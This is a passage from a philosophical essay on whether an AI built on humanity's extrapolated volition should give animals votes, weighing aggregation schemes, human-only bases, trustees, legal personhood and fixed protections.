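A totalist could avoid this by holding that music, philosophy and other distinctively human pleasures add vastly more to welfare than anything a mouse enjoys, but would then pave over the wilderness to make room for people. O'Brien finds both worlds unappealing because each lacks wild animals and almost all other species, and he suspects that totalism leaves something out. The jump from one world to the other resembles the all-or-nothing division of land that results when an AI adds up weighted utilities.

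Defenders of totalism often reply that Parfit's crowd is imaginary. If the happy population is ten billion people and life in the crowd is a hundredth as good, the crowd has to exceed a trillion to have more total welfare, and the Earth probably couldn't support that many people. O'Brien answers that this reply is much weaker for small animals, since people already farm hundreds of billions of fish and crustaceans a year. The reply doesn't help at all when the question is who gets a vote, because the nematodes already exist.

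On another theory, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some critical level. This would stop a large population of barely happy people from outweighing a smaller, happier one. In *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, Williamson (2021) argues that the theory faces problems once there are several species, whether they share one critical level or each has its own.

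Cato and Ishida (2022), in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, prove a precise version of this dilemma for two species with different critical levels, neither below zero. If the insects' level is zero, enough barely happy insects are better than any number of very happy humans. If it is above zero, insects whose welfare is positive but below that level have lives that are good for them but count against the world. One miserable human would then be better than a large enough number of these insects. This second result is worse for the insects than exclusion, because it counts their good lives as a loss.

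Cato and Ishida's proof suggests that the conflict isn't limited to extrapolation bases, but the parallel with voting is inexact. An aggregation rule for existing beings doesn't have to determine which population would be best, so the proof doesn't rule out a fair voting scheme.

### Refusing to add up small claims

If a health service had to choose between saving one young person's life and sparing other people a mild headache for a day, many people would save the life, however many headaches there were. But if the alternative were preventing paraplegia, many of the same people would choose that once it spared enough people. This pattern is called limited aggregation, because only sufficiently serious claims can add up to outweigh a life. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports that 64% of the 532 people in an online survey answered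 this way, but warns that the sample, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, isn't representative.

Voorhoeve also offers a test for which claims to add up. You may spend your own money to save yourself from paraplegia even if it could have saved a stranger's life, but not to spare yourself a headache. A claim counts only if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. The AI then adds up the claims that pass, giving stronger ones more weight.

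This would block some of the worst results of simple addition, such as ruining every human life to make every ant's life very slightly better, because improvements that small wouldn't count against a human life.

But ants also starve and drown. An insect that lives for a year and has a welfare range of 0.013, the median for black soldier flies, can have about as much welfare in its whole life as a human can in five days. Whether its claim to stay alive counts against a human life depends on whether you compare what each would lose directly or by each being's own standards.

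If the two are compared directly, five days is tiny next to a human lifetime, so insects' lives would never count when a human life was at stake. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, points out that people can almost always use their resources to save human lives, for example by giving to an effective charity, so they would never have a reason to help such animals. Even the minutes they spend freeing bees from rooms would add up to time they could have spent helping humans.

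He also imagines a being that you could benefit a million times as much as any human. You can help either that being or a billion humans, and helping the humans would do a thousand times as much good in total. A rule that ignores comparatively tiny benefits would still choose the being, because each human's benefit is tiny compared with its own. Few humans would accept that result, so it is hard to see why we should apply the same rule to insects.

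Lohmar tentatively concludes that a benefit should count if it is large enough either in absolute terms or relative to what its recipient could ever have. On this principle, no number of headaches can outweigh a human life, but enough bees' lives can, so the number of insects matters again. If the AI valued an insect's life at five days of human life, about 6,000 insects would count for as much as one person. With 2.4 million ants for each human, ants would outweigh humanity by about 400 to one.

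Eggel and Martin, in *Limited aggregation for resolving human-wildlife conflicts*, reach a similar view even though they assume that animals matter less than humans. They think serious animal interests could outweigh serious human ones at a ratio of, say, 1,000 to one, which would put the mass culling of wild animals to prevent disease in doubt. They deny that insects would always win, partly because an insect's interests would have a low value. A low value alone would keep ants from outvoting humans only if an ant's life were worth less than one 2.4-millionth of a human's. Their other reason is that an insect's interests may not be similar enough to a human's to be added up against them. That would exclude ants from the most serious conflicts, but if the interests are similar enough, humans may still be swamped.

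This rule also poses a problem for an AI that decides about the whole world at once. Voorhoeve discusses a choice between saving one person's life, preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia and saving a billion people from losing a finger. Suppose a lost finger counts against paraplegia but not against death. If the life isn't at stake, the rule saves the fingers. If the life is at stake too, the rule prevents the paraplegia instead, although the person still dies. He defends this by comparing it to a promise, which can rule out one of your options even if you then do something better than keeping it. But if an AI treated everything it did as a single choice, somebody's life would always be at stake, so minor human claims, as well as the ants', might never count.

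### Influence that grows ever more slowly

A designer could drop the condition that weight depends only on the individual. Square-root weighting does this but still leaves humans with only a few millionths of the influence. A logarithm grows much more slowly than a square root. If each group's weight were the base-10 logarithm of its population, humans would have a weight of 9.9, wild fish 15, soil arthropods 19 and nematodes 20.6, giving humans about 15% of the total.

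This compromise barely responds to large changes in population. If nine tenths of the fish died, their weight would fall only from 15 to 14. The result also depends on how animals are grouped, since listing ants separately from other soil arthropods would cut the human share to 12%.

A scheme like this also makes a dispute depend on animals that have nothing to do with it. Suppose a village wants to drain a lake that contains a million fish. If every other fish in the world had died out, each fish in the lake would have about 400 million times as much weight, even though the village and the lake were the same. This violates what Cato and Ishida call existence independence, the principle that beings unaffected by a choice shouldn't change which option is better. A defender might reply that a vote doesn't measure worth, and that how much say you have always depends on who else is voting. That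 is a fair reply for a decision about the whole world, but it is much less convincing for a decision about one lake.

*Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* suggests using two thresholds instead. The first is met when individuals can flourish in the way members of their species do, and the second when the population is large enough to sustain that. An AI could then aim for enough animals of each species rather than as many as possible. Someone would still have to define flourishing for a nematode and explain why animals beyond a viable population should have less claim to it.

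### Putting humans first

Strict priority compares outcomes for humans first and considers animals only to break ties. Cato and Ishida show that this avoids both problems with critical levels, though they recognise that critics will call it speciesist. In an extrapolation base, it would also exclude animals in effect, because an AI combining 8.3 billion detailed human volitions would almost never find two options exactly equal for humans.

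A more promising version gives priority to certain needs instead of always to humans. Eggel and Martin discuss proposals by the philosophers James Sterba and Donald VanDeVeer that roughly fit this pattern. Basic human needs come first, then basic animal needs, then human luxuries. Under this ranking, people may defend their crops and their lives but may not hunt foxes for fun, however many hunters enjoy it.

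An AI could follow the same order. No number of ants could outweigh people's need for food, so humans wouldn't be swamped where it matters most. Animals wouldn't be excluded either, because their survival would always take priority over human entertainment. The scheme doesn't need an exponent or a headcount to do this. It gives up the condition that influence is proportional to weight, because nothing lower in the order can outweigh anything above it.

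Eggel and Martin reject this order because it ignores numbers when both sides have basic needs at stake, so it would allow people to kill millions of healthy animals to prevent a serious disease in a few humans. They have a point, but any rule that counts animals' numbers in such cases will let ants outweigh people if there are enough of them, unless it sets the ants' interests aside for some other reason.

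The order could also leave humans much worse off. They would get little beyond necessities until the AI had enough for every animal, perhaps thirty times what humanity needs. If necessities are only food, shelter and basic medicine, humans might have to give up most of what they now own. A designer could avoid this by counting more things as human necessities, but that soon leaves nothing for the animals. If every treatment that could prolong a human life counts as a necessity, for example, the AI might never provide for the animals.

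## Are animals shut out if only humans vote but humans care about them?

Animals aren't necessarily shut out when only humans vote. People who care about hens can use part of their influence to help them, and if they use enough, the AI will look after hens even though hens have no votes. Worms can't outvote humans under this arrangement, however many there are, because adding worms adds no votes. But animals then get only what humans decide to give them. Trustees, legal rights and fixed protections could make animals less dependent on human goodwill, though someone still has to set the terms, and the number of animals affected often matters again when protections conflict.

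### Why Yudkowsky would leave animals out

In the Arbital article on CEV, Yudkowsky gives three reasons for keeping mammals out of the base. First, people who want them in could be wrong, and including them might make the mistake permanent. Second, if people would decide, after enough thought, that they ought to care about mammals or even give them votes, their extrapolated volitions will make that decision for them. Third, he worries that extrapolated animals might want terrible things.

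Yudkowsky's remaining reason is fairness between people. Some people may not care about animals even after extrapolation, and the programmers have no special reason to side with those who do. If you want animals protected and most people are indifferent, he thinks you should have to use some of your own influence to protect them. Building the protection in from the start would give you what you want and leave you all your influence for other things.

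Yudkowsky considers fairness particularly important because the arguments about mistakes and terrible wishes would also justify excluding most of humanity. The people building the AI could say that including strangers might be a mistake, that their own extrapolated volitions would correct the omission if strangers deserved a vote, and that strangers' wishes might be horrible. He answers that "everyone alive" is a natural place to draw the line, and that people could settle on it without much bargaining. It includes everybody who might support the project, allow it to go ahead or get angry at being left out, and other mammals don't do any of these things.

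Yudkowsky gives several reasons for including powerless people, such as infants. Ignoring them seems unkind, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. But ignoring a hen can also be unkind, and many hens will live in that future too. Keeping the boundary simple is a better reason to treat infants and hens differently, but it is a reason of convenience.

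The fairness argument also treats protecting animals as something their human supporters want, as others might want a park. Moret thinks animals have a claim of their own. If a stranger is beating a child, nobody thinks the parents should have to give up their say on taxes to make it stop. So whether the hen's defenders should have to give up their say on other issues depends on whether she has a similar claim, which the two sides dispute.

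### A coalition of those who could fight over the AI

*Moral Alignment*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, proposed making AI good for all sentient beings without relying on human concern for animals. One commenter, Julian Bradshaw, agreed that it isn't quite just for an AI to draw its values only from humans. If only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings in a society were human, Bradshaw wrote, it would clearly be wrong to treat the rest as secondary. But Bradshaw doubted that many people would want a mollusk's values to count as much as their own.

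Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this confuses morality with game theory. Each person would ideally like the AI to follow only their own values, but they share control because they have to cooperate to get it built. Nobody needs a cow's cooperation, so the cow gets no vote, but this implies nothing about how much she matters. If some people in the base care about cows, cows will get a share of the future through them.

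A commenter objected that real bargaining would give much more influence to heads of state and the staff of AI companies than to everyone else. Habryka favours equal votes for all living people partly because the rule is simple. He fears that the more complicated the terms, the more likely people are to race for control of the AI instead of agreeing. Another commenter imagined vegans demanding votes for animals, other people votes for trees or dead ancestors, and believers insisting that God's wishes count infinitely. If each group refused to join until its demand was met, there would be no agreement, and the powerful would decide.

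This is a good practical reason to start with humans. But it doesn't explain why an uncontacted tribe should have the same vote as a president, since the tribe has no more power over the project than the cow does. Habryka's argument justifies the tribe's vote only if we add either a preference for simple rules or some concern for fairness to the powerless, and that concern seems to extend to animals.

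### Influence on loan

Dearnaley reached a similar position after failing to find weights that worked. He would give animals moral worth indirectly, through humans who care about their wellbeing. He expects this to benefit large, cute, fluffy animals most, or at least those visible to the naked eye.

Suppose people in a base of 8.3 billion equal voters use 1% of their influence to help animals. Animals then have the equivalent of 83 million votes, however many animals there are. If all of these votes went to the world's 24 billion farmed birds and mammals, each would have about 1/290 of a vote. Under weighted Nash bargaining over the ice-free land, each would get about 54 square metres. If people instead spread the votes evenly over every animal in the reference populations, including the worms, there would be one vote for every 5.4 trillion animals.

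The lenders decide which animals benefit, so a popular species can gain a great deal of influence. If a tenth of the animals' share went to a species with 2,000 members, each member would have more influence than 4,000 votes. A mite with an equally strong interest might get nothing. Lent influence keeps humans from being outvoted, but it can still effectively exclude most animals.

Yudkowsky's claim that a small group could prevent cruelty to animals depends on how much everyone else would lose by giving up that cruelty. If the AI adds up strength of preference, a group of 1% of humanity wins when each member cares more than 99 times as much as each person on the other side. Such a gap is plausible if the majority would barely notice the difference between farmed meat and a perfect substitute, but much less plausible if they care deeply about something that harms animals, such as keeping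 nature wild.

How animals fare also depends on the rules for settling disagreements. When Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's objection to bargaining from an imagined lottery, he gave up a rule that would have strengthened cruel minorities but also given animals' defenders some leverage against an indifferent majority. *Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures*, an essay on the EA Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, describes an arrangement without vetoes in which each person gets a share of natural resources to use as they like. People who love animals could look after animals within their own share, but they would have to offer others something in exchange for treating animals better elsewhere.

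### What if only men could vote?

Moret asks why anyone would trust human goodwill to protect animals when they wouldn't trust a similar arrangement among people. An AI could extrapolate only the volitions of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Everyone else's interests would then count only as far as the men or the executive cared about them after reflection. They might turn out to care about everyone equally, but Moret thinks most people would still reject both schemes in favour of ordinary CEV, because the chance that the men or the executive wouldn't care enough is too high.

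He argues that animals have even less reason to rely on humans than women have to rely on men. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and humans have inflicted enormous suffering on farmed animals for the small benefit of how they taste. If men had confined and killed women on a similar scale, anybody choosing an extrapolation base would be much more suspicious of one that contained only men.

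One reply is that women can say what they want for the world, so a base without them would lose views that nobody else could supply. It is much less clear that a hen has such views. If excluded, she would mainly lose protection, which humans could in principle provide. This makes a human-only base easier to defend than a male-only one, but Moret's question of whether humans would provide that protection remains open.

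Factory farming is also weaker evidence about extrapolated humans than about present ones. Many people know little about the farms, enjoy the food and would find it inconvenient to change. Extrapolation would remove their ignorance, and an advanced AI could make a cheap substitute for the food. But plenty of people who know how farms treat hens still buy the eggs, so better information may not be enough.

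Moret most fears suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Humans might spread wildlife to other planets because they value life or enjoy nature, or accidentally carry microbes there that eventually evolve into sentient animals. They might also run detailed simulations of natural environments or human history that contain beings able to suffer. Animals are more vulnerable than people in these cases, because a miserable human population would try to escape its situation, seize resources or stop having children, whereas wild animals keep reproducing without supervision.

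Under Sentientist CEV, the victims' own volitions would count as soon as they existed, and Moret expects the AI to step in. This would be an advantage over influence that depends on someone else noticing and caring, but it brings back the risk that the most numerous beings would outvote humans.

### Human values that might survive reflection

Brian Tomasik has long worried about suffering in the wild. In *CEV*, he considers why CEV wouldn't simply conclude that this suffering is bad, and answers that some humans hold values he doesn't want included. Some want to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering or to keep nature free from interference, and others believe sinners should burn forever. He thinks learning more would change some of these people's minds, but he doesn't expect it to change them all. He points to abortion, on which people still disagree after long and careful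 thought.

He also considers the choice of minds arbitrary, because designers put their own values into the process wherever they draw the line. This is a fair objection to a human-only base, but it also applies to Sentientist CEV, since choosing sentience as the test is a value judgement too.

Tomasik thought a government or company would be very unlikely to adopt CEV. He preferred to spread concern for wild animals, so that whoever built a powerful AI might share it. Someone objected that CEV might detect such campaigns and cancel their effects. He replied that many things in history have influenced who holds which values, such as religions growing because they discouraged birth control, and that no procedure could undo all of these influences.

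In 2013 and 2014 he became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV. He still feared its possible conclusions, but he came to see compromise as accepting less than everything "in order to avoid getting nothing at all". His later view fits the coalition argument fairly well. Someone with unusual concerns about animals may do better with one guaranteed vote among billions than by trying to win outright.

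Yudkowsky's check on the final result could help animals if the project's contributors cared about them. In his example, if the contributors' extrapolated volitions rejected a future in which most people happily owned artificial people as slaves, the AI would run CEV again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore others' welfare given unchecked power. Yudkowsky argues that fairness to the majority doesn't require accepting slavery, because that would be unfair to the slaves.

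It is hard to see why contributors should have this power when the victims are artificial people but not when they are pigs. If "others" included animals, the fallback would remove any volition that would lead to pigs being farmed without regard for how they felt. The number of pigs wouldn't matter. But the contributors would be deciding for everyone which animals counted as others.

### Would extrapolated humans help wild animals?

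EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) asked whether AI that matches or surpasses human abilities will go well for animals if it goes well for humans. In Tremlett's (2026) discussion thread, *AGI & Animals*, Tristan Katz argued that any answer should focus on wild animals, since the great majority of animals are wild. More commenters disagreed than agreed that such AI would go well for animals if it went well for humans, though opinions varied widely.

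Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, which studies wild animal welfare, put the chance that AI that goes well for humans also goes well for animals at about 30%. He counts an outcome as good for animals only if they have more positive experience than negative, and a meaningfully better balance than today. He finds it plausible that advanced AI would end animal farming, because raising a whole animal to use parts of it is inefficient. No such economic pressure would reduce suffering in the wild. He is pessimistic mostly because he expects an AI that goes well for humans to follow something like the average person's present values, perhaps permanently.

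Michael Dickens was more hopeful in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*. He gave an 80% chance that something like CEV would be good for animals, and a 50% chance that an AI built with today's popular methods would be. He thought humanity was about twice as likely to have time to solve the problem properly as the popular methods were to work, so his overall estimate was 70%.

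These estimates conflict less than they seem to. Eckerström Liedholm is mainly predicting which values people will put into the AI, and he says he might change his mind if there were evidence that human safety required something more like CEV. Dickens's 80% is closer to an estimate of what extrapolated humans would want, but it is a personal judgement from an essay he calls speculation.

*Animal welfare concerns are dominated by post-ASI futures* explains how CEV itself could leave many wild animals suffering. Even if everything goes implausibly well and the AI follows humanity's extrapolated volitions, some people may still want to preserve parts of the Earth in their natural state, or to live a pastoral life among real, unmodified animals for as long as the universe lasts. If each person controls a share of resources, the AI might let them do so, just as Yudkowsky would have it let people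 choose their own pizza toppings.

Even a small group of people who want to keep nature as it is could preserve many wild animals. If 1% of people used a proportional share of the land for this, that land would contain about 10¹⁷ soil arthropods at present densities. If humanity settled a thousand planets like Earth, the same share would be ten planets of wild animals.

The author expects most of these people to accept giving up the suffering in exchange for something they value more. An AI might offer them a forest that looked and felt the same but whose animals suffered much less. Such a trade would fail with anyone who wanted the animals unmodified for their own sake. It also depends on other people caring enough about mites and worms to offer it.

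*Animals will be ok if humans are ok* argues that 1% of extreme abundance would still be extreme abundance. By a rough estimate, satisfying every animal would take thirty times what humanity needs, so 1% would be enough once total resources reached 3,000 times humanity's needs. A civilization spread over many planets might have that much. But this assumes that people would use the 1% to make animals' lives good. Someone who loves wilderness might use it to create more wilderness, which would contain more hungry animals.

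### When asking for votes makes things worse

Moret concedes that campaigning for Sentientist CEV could backfire if some of the people with power over the AI strongly prefer ordinary, human-only CEV. Their opposition could leave animals with less protection than they would have under ordinary CEV.

He also worries about near misses. An AI designed to care about all sentient beings would have to identify them and represent what they want. If an error reversed its goal, it could use that knowledge to frustrate all those wishes. A less ambitious AI might do less damage because it would have no reason to create or pay attention to so many sentient minds.

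Eckerström Liedholm shares the concern about ambition. He suspects an AI that follows idealized values is much harder to build safely than one that obeys its creators, so pushing for the ideal on animals' behalf could do more harm than good. He would try to get animal welfare into the documents that guide AI behavior, without making it the overriding goal.

These risks explain why someone could think animals deserve votes and still support a human-only base. They also give that person a reason to look for other kinds of protection.

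### Trustees who don't count heads

In John Rawls's original position, people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be. Since anyone might be poor or ill, they have reason to choose rules they could accept whoever they turn out to be. The philosophers Páez and Magaña add a second stage, in which trustees deliberate on behalf of animals.

The animals' share depends on whether their trustees can reopen what humans decide in the first stage. If they can't, and humans settle their own rights first, the trustees can only divide whatever is left. If they can, the designer has to decide how much say they have. Ten trustees in a council of a hundred, for example, would have a tenth of the votes whether they represented a thousand animals or a trillion.

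The number of animals of each kind can still affect how the trustees deliberate. Suppose a trustee doesn't know which animal she represents and is equally likely to represent any of them. She will almost certainly represent a nematode. If she tries to get the best result on average, she will care mostly about nematodes unless she thinks they feel almost nothing.

Rawls's own approach is to make the worst-off position as good as possible. A trustee who followed it could ignore how many animals were in each position, so a billion suffering mites would have no more priority than one. She would still have to compare the misery of a mite with that of a caged hen, and she might devote all her effort to the single worst life when the same effort could help millions of animals whose lives were only slightly better.

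Trustees could also decide to change the animals. Moret cites Páez and Magaña's argument that there are democratic reasons to raise animals' mental abilities to at least the level of most humans. If the trustees did this for ants and the ants then claimed equal votes, the fixed number of seats would be hard to defend.

### Legal persons without votes

Sebo has argued that insects should be legal persons. He thinks this follows from combining the usual grounds for legal personhood with the usual ways of dealing with risk and uncertainty. On his argument, lawmakers should take seriously the chance that insects are sentient, even if it isn't certain that they are.

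A legal person can have legal rights or duties. Companies are legal persons but don't vote in national elections, and newborn babies have rights that adults enforce for them. An ant could similarly have a right against pointless cruelty, which a human guardian would defend in court, but no say in anything else. Legislators and judges would decide what the right covered, so humans would still set the animals' share.

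The ants' numbers wouldn't matter as long as the right was narrow and absolute. A court could forbid torturing ants for fun without counting the ants or the people who enjoyed it. Numbers would matter if the court had to balance interests. In a case about spraying a field, for example, a judge might weigh a farmer's livelihood against ten million insects. If the judge shared Sebo's view of equal welfare and added up the interests, the insects could win even if each counted for much less because of doubt about its sentience.

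A superintelligent AI acting as the judge would make this more serious. Human courts hear only a few cases, and someone has to pay to bring each one. An AI could detect every harm to every legal person. It would need a rule for how many small harms justify restricting a human.

### Protections that no vote can override

A designer could also write limits into the AI's instructions, such as a ban on creating animals whose lives would contain more suffering than happiness. No majority, human or animal, could remove these limits. The designer would set the animals' share by choosing the limits, and that share wouldn't shrink if people stopped caring about animals.

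Yudkowsky objects to fixing such things in advance because the designer might be wrong and because others never agreed to it. The objection is weaker against a narrow ban on cruelty than against giving animals a vote, since a ban doesn't let an animal's strange wishes shape the future. Making the ban amendable would reduce the risk of a permanent mistake, but the protection would then depend on the votes of whoever could amend it.

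Fixed rules can also go wrong in cases that nobody foresaw. According to Eckerström Liedholm, Amanda Askell, who works on the AI model Claude at Anthropic, argues that a model trained to follow a strict rule even when it can predict a bad result may learn the wrong lesson about how to behave. Claude's guidelines instead list the welfare of animals and all sentient beings as one consideration among many. Dickens guesses that this wouldn't lead an AI to ban factory farming against the wishes of the people it works for. Weighing animal welfare against other considerations avoids some of the problems of a strict rule, but those considerations could outweigh it every time.

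Whether the number of animals matters again depends on what the protections require. Rules that only forbid the AI to do things seldom conflict, because it can usually obey all of them by doing nothing. It can refrain from torturing a hen and also from torturing a million mites. But such rules would do little for most wild animals, which starve or get eaten without the AI's involvement.

Even a ban on harm would need an exception for very small animals, since an AI that had to avoid killing any nematodes could hardly plough a field. The designer would have to exclude nematodes or permit deaths that were a side effect of growing food. If the designer permitted such deaths whenever the benefit was large enough, the AI would have to weigh that benefit against the number of animals killed.

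Rules that tell the AI to rescue animals conflict much more often. The AI can't both feed every hungry animal and save every animal from being eaten if some predators accept only live prey. When it can't save them all, it needs a way to choose. It could save as many animals as possible, which favours the smallest and most numerous, or weight them, which brings back the problem of setting the weights. It could also draw lots, but if every animal had an equal chance, nearly all of those chosen would be worms.
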